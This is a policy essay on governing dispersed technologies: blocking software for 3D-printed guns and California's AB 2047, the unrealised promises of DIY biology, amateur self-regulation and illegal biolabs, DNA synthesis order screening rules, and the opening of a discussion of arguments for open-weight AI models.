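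The software may also block harmless objects, since a pipe or a wall hook can look like part of a gun. Even a small error rate matters when gun parts are rare. Suppose people start 10 million print jobs a year, 1,000 of them for gun parts, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking one harmless job in 1,000. It would block 900 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless jobs, so roughly eleven of every twelve blocked jobs would be harmless. Stricter software would catch more gun parts but also block more harmless jobs.

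Mir and Braun (2026), in *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, object to the effect on privacy. The coalition argued that printers lack the computing power to do the comparison, so owners would have to send every design to a company's servers. The Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy, which have fought for copyleft, both joined the opposition. They had reason to worry, because one approach in the June version of the bill would have made printers accept instructions from only one approved program. The California Rifle & Pistol Association added that the costs would fall on small businesses and hobbyists, while criminals would ignore the law or buy printers elsewhere.

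Legislators and their supporters don't claim that the software will catch everything. The June version of California's bill prohibited the state from demanding a perfect detection rate. The police chiefs argued that it is better to stop a gun during manufacture than to arrest somebody after a shooting. Barros Farrar describes supporters as betting that the inconvenience will discourage most would-be makers. The 40-bit limit on encryption worked in much the same way. Inconvenience could well deter a curious teenager, but it is much less likely to deter somebody who makes guns for sale and so has a good reason to learn how to avoid the software.

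### What became of California's bill

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version, AB 2047, into law on 26 September 2026, along with nine other gun bills (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026)). The legislature had already weakened it considerably. The June version would have banned the sale of printers without blocking software, starting on 1 December 2029, and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. Later versions dropped both the fixed date and the crime (CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026)).

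The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking software. If ASTM has published one that demonstrates the technology is feasible, the department has two years to write rules. The sales ban starts a year after that. If ASTM has published no such standard by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

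The condition is a reasonable answer to people who said the software couldn't work, because the ban applies only if they turn out to be wrong. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that ASTM will never publish a standard and that the law is therefore "effectively neutered", because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects and designers could make a weapon look like a hand drill. But committee staff had heard in June that ASTM expected to publish a few months before September 2028. A standard could also accept imperfect detection, so his argument doesn't show that one is impossible.

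If ASTM publishes in mid-2028 and the department takes its full two years, the ban will begin around the middle of 2031. Morales (2026) points out in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that it won't apply to printers people already have. Decker put the number of 3D printers worldwide at more than three million in 2026. Californians will have about five more years to buy printers that don't block firearm printing.

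## Cheap biology tools and the skill they did not replace

In the early 2000s some scientists expected that cheap DNA would let amateurs make new living things almost as easily as they could print an object from a file with a 3D printer. DNA became cheap, but most of the organisms and medicines that amateurs promised have not appeared.

### Computers as the model

The physicist Rob Carlson was arguing for amateur biology well before DIYbio.org existed. In *DARPA Open-Source Biology Letter*, Carlson and Brent (2000) asked the US military's research agency for money to start "Open Source Biology". They wanted a public stock of genetic parts that would work together, which they called a "kernel", like the core of an operating system. They complained that only four corporations had the materials and patent rights to engineer most crop plants.

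A year later, in *Biological Technology in 2050*, Carlson (2001) predicted that machines for reading and writing DNA would move from universities and big companies to small businesses, "and eventually to the home garage and kitchen". He expected garage biology to be well underway by 2050. He thought the methods had already spread too widely for any single country to steer the technology by controlling research within its borders.

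In the most famous forecast, *Our Biotech Future*, Freeman Dyson (2007) predicted that biotechnology would dominate people's lives over the next fifty years at least as much as computers had over the previous fifty. The computing pioneer John von Neumann had imagined computers as large central facilities, and Dyson thought the public was making the same mistake about genetic engineering, which it associated with companies like Monsanto. He foresaw kits for gardeners to design roses and for breeders to design pets, and eventually games in which small children would grow real seeds and eggs. But he called the dangers serious and wrote that "rules and regulations will be needed".

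Meredith Patterson took more from the cypherpunks in *A Biopunk Manifesto* (2010). She followed the form of Eric Hughes's manifesto and repeated his impossibility claim almost word for word, writing that "a widely dispersed research community cannot be shut down". She suggested Linus Torvalds and Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, as modern equivalents of Benjamin Franklin and Marie Curie. Her biopunks would design cheap equipment for anyone who wanted it. They opposed laws against owning it and rejected the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an activity until they know it is safe.

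All of them were drawing on the history of computing. Early computers were expensive and needed specialist staff. Then chips became cheap and manufacturers settled on standard parts, and soon people could use a computer without knowing what a transistor was. In biology, cheap DNA would take the place of cheap chips, and the standard parts would come from BioBricks, a public registry of genetic sequences. Students add to the registry through iGEM, a yearly contest to build genetic systems that work in living cells (Keulartz and van den Belt, 2016, *DIY-Bio*). An amateur would then be able to choose parts from the registry, order the DNA and put it into a cell, with no more expertise than it takes to assemble a computer.

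One weakness of the analogy is that a memory chip works the same way in every computer it fits, but a genetic part may work well in one cell and badly in another, or stop working when placed next to a different gene.

### How far prices fell

| Item | Earlier price | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | About $95 million in 2001 | $525 in 2022 | About 180,000-fold |
| Writing a gene 1,000 bases (DNA letters) long | $25,000 in 1999 | $20 in 2017 | 1,250-fold |

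The figures for sequencing, or reading DNA, come from NHGRI, the US government's genome institute, via DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. They exclude the cost of interpreting the data, a cost that has fallen much less. In 2024 the sequencing company Illumina claimed a price of $200, according to Front Line Genomics.

The cost figures for DNA synthesis, or writing DNA, come from Carlson's *DNA Synthesis Cost Data* (2022). They are rough because he collected many of them by phone. By these figures, the cost halved every 21 months, which fits the forecast of 18 to 24 months in his 2010 book, quoted in The Technium's *DYI Garage Biotech*.

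At that rate, a base would have cost less than a tenth of a cent by January 2026. That month the DNA company Elegen (2026) announced what it called industry-leading prices, starting at seven cents a base. Elegen sells long, carefully checked DNA, so the comparison isn't exact, but the price decline has probably slowed. Carlson had explained why it might. Chip makers could sell more transistors every year because each new computer needed more of them, but a manufacturer needs only one copy of a finished DNA sequence, since cells will copy it for free. Synthesis companies therefore struggled to grow and often sold below cost, and many went bankrupt.

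Reading DNA has become cheap. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) describes a machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year, with about an hour of human work to start each run. The machine has replaced a great deal of skilled labour, but it is made for large facilities, so an amateur who wants a genome read sends a sample to a company that owns one.

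### What stayed difficult

In *Splice It Yourself* (2005), Carlson told readers of Wired that they could buy a basic home laboratory for $1,000, but warned that working with genes takes real skill, which he hoped robots would learn.

*Life Hackers* (Ledford, 2010) describes a man who tried in his garage to develop a way of measuring tiny amounts of protein. He had a physics doctorate and years of experience in a molecular biology institute, but the project still stalled. He could buy one ingredient in a contaminated form for about $3,000 or a clean form for about $50,000, and the cheaper one he chose wasn't clean enough. He thought an experienced biochemist would have finished sooner for the same money. He said that people used to think of biology as both expensive and difficult, and that although the cost had changed, "it's still hard."

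Much of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The sociologist Claire Marris compares it to a chef's secrets that aren't in any recipe. A trained biologist can often see that a culture looks wrong, or correctly guess which ingredient made an experiment fail, without being able to explain exactly how.

Cheap materials can't make up for a lack of skill. Suppose a project has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 70% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the beginner will need about 35 attempts on average. If the materials for each attempt cost $1,000, the total is $35,000. Cutting their price by 90% reduces the total to $3,500, but the beginner still needs 35 attempts, which will take almost three years at one a month. An expert who gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 60%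 of attempts and usually needs only one or two.

If the beginner checked each step and repeated only the ones that failed, the work would take about 14 steps in total instead of 350. But knowing which step failed is a large part of what the expert has learned. The calculation also assumes that each try is independent, whereas someone who has misunderstood a step may get it wrong every time.

Researchers have found the same problem in professional laboratories. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel examined how scientists in New York built a poliovirus in 2002 from DNA they ordered by post. Although many people concluded that anyone could now do the same, Vogel found that the work had relied on the team's long experience with the virus, and that even trained people struggled to prepare one of the ingredients reliably from written instructions.

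Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared past biological weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that the skill belonged to teams more than to individuals or documents, so programmes lost it when they moved people around or kept colleagues from talking. One of her cases was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some scientifically trained members. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. It used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill.

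Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Marris drew on this kind of research in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) to argue that policymakers were wrong to assume synthetic biology had already made expertise unnecessary. They said that engineering with standard parts was still mostly an aspiration and that professional teams struggled with it too.

These studies show convincingly that the work was hard, but they are weaker evidence that it will stay hard. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (2024) estimates that a new technique now takes less than four and a half years to get from a few specialists to people with fairly little skill or money, and that the time is shrinking. Companies turn difficult procedures into kits. Inserting a gene into bacteria was a major achievement in 1973, and teenagers now do it in school. But companies make kits for tasks that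 many customers repeat, and making something new usually involves steps that no kit covers. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI can give beginners the advice they would otherwise get from an experienced colleague.

If thousands of people attempted something dangerous, each with a 2.8% chance of success, some might succeed. The difficulty of the work is therefore a reason to worry less about each amateur, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will fail.

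### The glowing plant

The best-known DIY biology project began on the fundraising site Kickstarter in 2013. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Kickstarter’s Glowing Plant Left Backers in the Dark* (2016), the organisers raised $484,013 to make plants that glow in the dark. They promised a plant within 12 months to anyone who gave $40, and a glowing rose for $150. The project's leader, Antony Evans, had a mathematics degree and had marketed mobile apps. His scientific partner, Kyle Taylor, had a doctorate in plant science.

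The team designed the genes on a computer and ordered the DNA by post, as Carlson had imagined, but had trouble getting the genes to work in plants. The project needed six added genes to work together, and plants tend to switch off added genes. Early in 2016 the team tested plants with a set of genes it was sure would work, but the plants gave off no light. Inserting the genes had apparently broken one of them.

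Alexander Krichevsky could have warned them how hard the work would be. The dimly glowing tobacco plant he made in 2010 had taken him and a team at a well-equipped university three years. By July 2016 the seeds were two years late, and the company had turned to a patchouli-scented moss, which needed only one extra gene. In 2017 Evans told backers that work on the glowing plant had stopped.

No regulator had prevented it. Keulartz and van den Belt note that the organisers had checked in advance that releasing the plants would be legal, provided they inserted the genes with a gene gun instead of bacteria. Environmental groups called this a loophole and tried to stop the project, but failed.

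A glowing plant did eventually reach American buyers in early 2024, when a company called Light Bio began selling a $29 petunia that gives off a soft green light. The glow comes from the genes of a glowing mushroom and uses a substance that plants already make, so the petunia needs no special food. An international team worked out the mushroom's chemistry and showed in 2020 that it worked in plants. Keith Wood, one of Light Bio's founders, had helped make the first glowing plant in 1986. The idea was sound, but specialists needed decades to turn it into a product.

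### Insulin and cheese

Anthony Di Franco, who has type 1 diabetes, founded the Open Insulin project in 2015 at Counter Culture Labs, a community laboratory in Oakland, California. The group wanted to develop a method that anyone could use to make insulin, and eventually to have small local producers compete with the three companies that dominate the market. It has reported progress with engineered microbes, but more than ten years later patients still can't get insulin from it.

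The biotechnology industry first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and took four more years to get it approved as a medicine. A manufacturer has to purify the insulin, keep it sterile and make every dose the same strength, because a wrong dose can kill. Regulators check all of this, and cheaper DNA helps with none of it. Many Americans got cheaper insulin in 2023, when the three big companies cut some list prices by 70% or more under political pressure.

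Another group at the same laboratory, together with the BioCurious laboratory in Silicon Valley, set out to make cheese from milk proteins grown in yeast. *Real Vegan Cheese and the Artistic Critique of Biotechnology* (Wilbanks, 2017) draws on more than two years of membership in the group. It had made no cheese by then, and Wilbanks thought its main product was an appealing picture of biotechnology without big corporations. But people with very different backgrounds, including school pupils and stay-at-home mothers with science doctorates, had taught each other a good deal of biology.

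Community laboratories are best at teaching. DIYbio began with sessions in which amateurs extracted DNA using household items, as The Tech's *As Synthetic Biology Becomes Affordable, Amateur Labs Thrive* (2008) reported. By 2016 DIYbio.org listed 86 groups or spaces around the world, according to MIT Technology Review. Even the glowing plant led one backer, who felt he had "been taken for $250", to start studying genetic engineering.

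Amateurs were also good at making equipment cheaper. Two of them designed OpenPCR, a DNA-copying machine that sold as a $600 kit when professional models cost more than $2,000. In 2009 Kay Aull built a laboratory in her bedroom closet for around $1,000, tested herself for the mutation behind her father's iron-storage disease, and found that she carried it.

Dyson hoped that cheap tools would take biotechnology out of the hands of big corporations and bring wealth to poor villages. The farmer and essayist Wendell Berry objected in a letter to the New York Review of Books, asking how the rural poor could control a technology when companies patented the genes. So far Berry has been closer to right. After a series of mergers, four companies dominate engineered crops, the same number Carlson and Brent counted in 2000.

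### A survey of 359 amateurs

Journalists, meanwhile, worried that amateurs would be too successful. In 2012 The Atlantic published a scenario in which anonymous hobbyists design a virus to kill the US president in 2016. While others talked about anthrax, Jason Bobe, one of DIYbio's founders, told Ledford that the amateurs were working at the level of 13-year-olds: "We're making $10 microscopes."

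The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, was the first to collect proper evidence. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reported on an online survey of 359 people, run from January to March 2013. Of the respondents, 82% were in the United States, and some skipped questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest qualification | 19% had a doctorate-level degree and 27% a master's |
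| Works in a community laboratory | 46% |
| Works only at home | 8% |
| Added a gene to bacteria in the last two years | About 45% |
| Synthesised a gene in the last two years | 13% |
| Used organisms that need more than the most basic safety precautions | 6%, or 12 of 210 people |

The results weaken the case for the fears. Most of the 12 people in the last row had used human cell lines, which don't cause disease themselves, and nearly everyone worked where others could see them. But the results also weaken the case for the hopes. In Grushkin and colleagues' analogy with computing, few of these people had ever written a program and fewer than half had installed one. Nearly half had a postgraduate degree, so the tools had done little to make education unnecessary, although many of the degrees may have been in other subjects.

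The survey is good evidence that typical amateurs could not do very much, but it can't rule out a small number of dangerous ones. People chose whether to take part, and somebody planning an attack would be unlikely to respond. Even if the 359 respondents had been a random sample, had answered honestly, and had included no dangerous people, about 0.8% of all amateurs could still have been dangerous. DIYbio's message board had 3,300 members at the time, so that could be 27 people.

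### The attack that officials expected

In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress warned in its report *World at Risk* that, unless governments acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. Grushkin and colleagues describe the warning more narrowly, as a forecast of a bioterrorist attack on the United States.

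No such attack happened. Syria's army killed hundreds of people with the nerve gas sarin in August 2013, but that was a government using a chemical weapon. Earlier that year, letters containing the poison ricin reached or nearly reached several American officials, including President Obama, and harmed none of them.

The commission's forecast made an exception for decisive action, but the commission can't easily claim that such action prevented an attack, because in January 2010 it gave the US government an F for its preparations to respond quickly to a biological one. A better defence is that "more likely than not" allows for being wrong. If the commissioners meant 60%, they expected such forecasts to be wrong four times in ten, so one miss is only mild evidence that they judged the risk badly. This defence doesn't help the many people who quoted the forecast as if the attack were certain.

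*What Rough Beast* attributes the anthrax letters of 2001, the worst biological attack in recent American history, to a scientist from a US weapons laboratory. The letters killed five people and infected 17 more. The FBI's suspect died before a trial, and a scientific review later found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the bureau had suggested. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the training and materials that amateurs lack.

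The fear of amateurs also did some harm. In 2004 federal agents in protective suits raided the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist who used bacteria in his work, and he needed four years to clear himself of mail-fraud charges.

### Nineteen years into a fifty-year forecast

| Prediction | Evidence up to 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson, 2001: DNA machines will reach the garage and kitchen | Amateurs own used equipment but order most of their DNA from companies, many of which screen the orders | Partly true |
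| Carlson, 2010: the cost of writing DNA halves every 18–24 months | It did until 2017, then probably slowed | Partly true |
| Dyson, 2007: gardeners will design roses with kits | Beginners can buy kits for engineering bacteria, but not roses | False so far |
| Patterson, 2010: nobody can shut down a dispersed research community | No government has made a serious attempt | Untested |
| US commission, 2008: a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction is likely by the end of 2013 | None took place | False |

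Dyson's forecast runs to 2057 and Carlson's to 2050, so it is too early to say that they were wrong. Dyson compared the fifty years after 2007 with the fifty before it, which makes 2026 the equivalent of 1976, the year Apple sold its first computer, a bare circuit board, to hobbyists. Experts are still optimistic. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) predicts that people will be able to grow anything they can encode in DNA "whenever and wherever needed".

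But in 1976, a program that worked on one hobbyist's computer would work on every other machine of the same model, so one skilled programmer could save thousands of other people the trouble of learning to program. Amateur biologists can share a DNA sequence just as easily, but whoever receives it still has to get it to work in a living cell.

Robots might eventually do the skilled lab work. Companies already run laboratories where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out much of the work. If these laboratories become cheap and good enough, amateurs may not need the skill that the glowing plant project lacked. But they would need an account with the company running the laboratory, and a government could require that company to check what its customers are making.

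## Self-regulation by amateur biologists and the control of DNA orders

Amateur biologists' version of the needlessness claim is that governments don't have to regulate them because they can write and enforce the rules themselves. They have rarely argued that they need no rules at all. American law left them room to regulate themselves, because federal safety rules for genetic engineering mainly bind institutions that take federal research money, and most amateurs take none.

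### Codes, shared laboratories and the FBI

Members of DIYbio.org's network drafted two codes of ethics in 2011, one at a European meeting and the other at a North American meeting. The law professor Lisa Ikemoto compares them in *DIY Bio: Hacking Life in Biotech's Backyard* (2017). Both call for open access, transparency, safety, education and peaceful purposes. The North Americans added "tinkering", which they expected to lead to innovation, and respect for the environment. The Europeans added modesty, community, respect, responsibility and accountability. Neither group set penalties or appointed anyone to investigate breaches.

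Shared laboratories have more power over their members. Genspace, which opened in New York in 2010, trains people in safety before they start and allows only organisms that need the most basic precautions. A laboratory like this can turn down a project or expel a member. It also has to satisfy a landlord and funders, unlike someone working in a garage.

DIYbio.org also set up an online service where amateurs could ask a biosafety professional questions. This helps only people who already suspect they have a problem.

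The FBI became involved around the time its case against the artist Steve Kurtz collapsed in 2008. Agents went to amateurs' conferences, got to know the people who ran community laboratories, and asked them to report anything suspicious. In 2012 the bureau invited amateurs from several countries to a workshop in California. Many European amateurs were wary of this, but American laboratories mostly cooperated.

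American DIY biology is a poor test of the claim that government regulation is unnecessary, because the amateurs were policing themselves while the FBI watched. Ikemoto considered three interpretations of the result: the law might have huge gaps, the FBI's soft approach might be working, or the codes might be "window dressing".

### Injections and kits

Josiah Zayner, who has a doctorate in biophysics and once worked at NASA, sells genetic engineering kits through his company, The Odin. In 2016 he began selling a kit for making fluorescent mead. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the glowing protein was a colour additive that nobody had shown to be safe to eat. Zayner published a statement that included an "Argument Against Regulation" and kept selling the kit.

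In 2017 Bavarian officials tested some of The Odin's kits, which should have contained a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria. They found bacteria that can cause disease, some of them resistant to antibiotics. The EU's disease control agency judged the risk to users to be low. Still, the hobbyists using the kits had apparently not found the contamination before a government laboratory did.

That October, at a conference in San Francisco, Zayner injected his arm with DNA meant to edit a gene that limits muscle growth. The same month Tristan Roberts, who has HIV, broadcast himself injecting an untested gene therapy from a small company called Ascendance Biomedical. In February 2018 the company's chief executive, Aaron Traywick, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment on stage in Austin, Texas. Nobody reported a serious injury or any benefit from these injections.

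The FDA responded in November 2017 with a public notice that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, is illegal. The notice did not forbid people to inject themselves. California passed a law in 2019 that, since January 2020, has required anyone selling a gene therapy kit there to state on the website and the package that it is not for self-administration.

Zayner told The Atlantic in February 2018 that he partly blamed himself for the trend and expected somebody to get hurt. This was a kind of self-correction, but it came after other people had copied him. The codes did not help, because neither list of principles mentions experiments on oneself.

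### Laboratories outside any community

In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold pregnancy and COVID tests. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis. One freezer was labelled "Ebola". The CDC relied on labels and tested none of the samples, and a congressional committee later criticised it for this.

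In May 2026, a federal court convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID tests and lying to the FDA. None of the charges concerned the biological materials. His lawyers have since had the chance to ask for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported another postponement of his sentencing in late October.

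On 31 January 2026 the FBI and local police searched a house in Las Vegas linked to Zhu. They sent in a robot first and took air samples, according to the Associated Press (2026). Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in a laboratory there and pointed out that Zhu had been in federal custody for three years. Local officials in California said they were alarmed but not surprised (Fresno Bee, *A biolab was found in Vegas*, 2026).

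The test results were much less alarming than the search. The tests identified materials for COVID and pregnancy tests, compounds for flu vaccines, and human blood and urine. Some samples were too old to test. *Test Results Are In for Las Vegas 'Bio-Lab' Investigation* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes Christopher Delzotto, the FBI agent in charge, as saying the bureau had concluded that "the community could not be harmed" by the contents.

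In *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, Howell (2026) argues that the two cases expose major weaknesses in American oversight. The Reedley case supports this well, because the authorities found the laboratory by accident and then prosecuted its owner, Zhu, for what he sold. The case is weak evidence about amateurs, since Zhu was running a business and had nothing to do with DIYbio.org or its codes, but it does show that a code can't protect the public from people who never joined the group that wrote it.

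### Why there have been so few incidents

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack or an outbreak to a DIY biology laboratory. This may be because self-regulation works, because few amateurs wanted to hurt anyone, or because those who did found the work too hard.

A clean record is very weak evidence about whether codes and shared laboratories work. Suppose one of 5,000 amateurs attempts something dangerous, with the 2.8% chance of success that a beginner had in the earlier ten-step example. The chance that no attempt succeeds is about 97% if codes and shared laboratories make no difference, and about 99% if they would stop such a person half the time. A clean record is therefore almost equally likely in both cases.

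Other data would tell us more.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Self-regulation works | Laboratories often stop or change risky projects, and their members have fewer accidents than equally skilled people working alone |
| Few amateurs want to do harm | Laboratories and police see few worrying proposals, even where there are no rules |
| The work is too hard | Amateurs also fail at harmless projects of similar difficulty, and incidents become more common as kits improve |

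Much of this information may already exist in the advice service's questions, the laboratories' lists of rejected projects and the FBI's tips, but nobody has compiled it. Accidents are a particular problem because American community laboratories usually have no duty to report them. An anonymous survey about spills, infections and abandoned projects would be cheap to run.

The third explanation, difficulty, has the best evidence, since amateurs have struggled with plenty of harmless projects. The self-injections come close to a natural test of the codes, because injecting oneself is easy and a few people wanted to do it. The codes didn't stop them. This makes it doubtful that the codes would stop someone planning an attack, who would care much less about the community's approval. They are more likely to have prevented accidents among people who wanted to be careful and didn't know how.

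### Absorbed or under-governed?

Ikemoto argues that DIY biology was never outside institutional science. The people behind its founding events mostly worked in synthetic biology laboratories or came through iGEM, the student contest, and many members have day jobs in universities or companies. Frederick Jackson Turner thought that open land on the American frontier had relieved pressure on eastern cities, and Ikemoto suggests that DIY biology does the same for institutional science by giving frustrated scientists somewhere to play.

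In her view, even the movement's openness suits companies. Under the BioBricks agreement, an inventor can patent a genetic part and still let others use it freely, which spares companies some expensive patent disputes when they develop products. She calls the result a private commons held together by contract. She also thinks amateurs accepted the industry's narrow idea of risk, which covers health, the environment and property but not who benefits from the science. She notes that amateurs claimed to regulate themselves, as most industries do.

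She sketches how the biotechnology industry might take over the movement completely, first through corporate workshops, then through success stories about elite scientists, and then through investors. She offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Some of it was already happening in 2017, when BioCurious offered corporate workshops and Genspace had money from a Goldman Sachs fund. Zayner fits her account less clearly. He has the doctorate and the business she would predict, but he argued with the FDA in public, which an established biotechnology company would be unlikely to do.

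People who think DIY biology is under-governed point out that regulators wrote the rules for universities and companies, so an amateur with no grant and no product may fall under none of them. This is compatible with most of what Ikemoto describes, because a hobbyist can share the industry's values without having its legal duties. The two views conflict over whether learning a profession's habits is enough to make people safe. It may be enough for the many amateurs who trained as scientists, but that is less convincing for a teenager with a kit.

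Europe is stricter. EU countries and Britain require people to notify the authorities, and sometimes get a permit, before genetically modifying microbes, even at home. In Germany, doing this outside a licensed laboratory can lead to a fine of up to €50,000. Such rules probably make the hobby smaller, but European amateurs still have community laboratories.

### Checking orders for DNA

Anyone can email a genetic sequence, but turning it into DNA takes machines and chemicals that few people own, so most people who want synthetic DNA have to order it from a company. Governments can't inspect every garage, which makes the supplier a good point of control. Control at the supplier works even if the customer has never heard of a code of ethics.

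Screening has two parts. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order. It also compares the requested DNA with a database of sequences of concern, meaning stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most customers never notice the screening, but if something matches, a trained person reviews the order and may ask what it is for. The company then fills the order, refuses it or reports it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, also recommends keeping records whenever sequences of concern are transferred.

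DNA suppliers began screening orders without a law requiring it. After scientists built a poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002, private groups developed screening software, which suppliers could choose to use from the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. This is also self-regulation, but the companies could lose their reputation and licence, and they had much more power to stop a dangerous project than a volunteer with a code of conduct.

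A company that screens DNA orders has to pay for software and expert reviewers, so a competitor that skips the checks can charge less.

### From guidance to law

The White House tried to fix this in April 2024 with a framework that would have required anyone with a federal life sciences grant to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that screened (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). On 5 May 2025, soon after the requirement was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They finished on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

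The new policy is stricter than the 2024 framework it replaced, under which suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. The standards agency NIST will test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers (CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Suppliers on the list must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

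Benchtop DNA synthesizers must not run a job unless an approved system has authorised it, apart from some limited offline use. New York wants similar controls on 3D printers to stop them making gun parts, but the market for synthesizers is far smaller and most buyers are institutions. Grantees who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

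But the policy binds only people who take federal research money. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out, it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and so nearly every amateur biologist. An amateur who orders from a company that also supplies universities will probably go through the same checks as a professor, because it is easier for the company to run one screening system than two, but no rule requires this. A later president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

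| Place | Measure | Is screening compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Health department guidance, 2023 | No |
| United States | White House policy, November 2026 | For suppliers that sell to federal grantees, in full from October 2027 |
| United States | Bills in both chambers of Congress | They would make it so for suppliers generally, but have not passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 | It would be once the law applies |
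| United Kingdom | Government guidance, October 2024 | No |

A bipartisan bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would apply screening rules to every company, foreign or domestic, that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, and would check compliance with audits and test orders (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that making screening a condition of access to the American market might spread it around the world faster than diplomacy would. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

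That worry is fair, because the industry wants this law. In June 2026 researchers, former White House officials and others signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and, more unusually, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Unlike the software companies that fought the encryption controls, DNA companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want the rule, since it would also bind their cheaper competitors.

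It is less clear how well screening works, because there are no good public figures on how many dangerous orders it has stopped, and a refused order doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a plan from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

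## The case for open-weight AI and its appeal to this history

The developer of an open-weight model can't check what people do with the file once they have downloaded it, whereas a company that sells DNA can check every order. Supporters of open weights know this but think the benefits are worth it, and they often cite free software and encryption as evidence.

The debate became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 beat some leading American models in Moonshot's own tests but trailed the best. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese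 laboratories.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They begin with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who rejected the idea that software would advance only under tight company control. They point out that open-source software now supports most of the internet. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

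### Four arguments

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Which claim it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People find and fix more flaws in a system they can examine, and anyone can examine open weights | Openness makes AI safer | Needlessness, in a mild form |
| Defence | Attackers will get advanced AI whatever the law says, and defenders need models as good as theirs | Restricting open models mainly hurts defenders | Impossibility |
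| Privacy | A company that runs a model can read its users' questions, and governments can demand them | Dissidents need models they can run themselves | Dispersal |
| Competition | A few companies will dominate AI if nobody else has good models, and open weights supply them | Open weights spread the gains | Dispersal |

The letter makes the inspection argument by stating that open-source software "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The record shows that transparency can be more secure, but it supports no stronger claim, since very few people read the code of neglected projects.

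Weights are also probably not open in the way source code is. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into its training data, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and the weights. An open-weight release includes only the weights, so users can run and adjust the model but can't fully study it. The research institute Ai2 published all three parts of its Olmo model, which let researchers add new information to the training data and watch the model memorise or forget it, something they couldn't have done with the weights alone.

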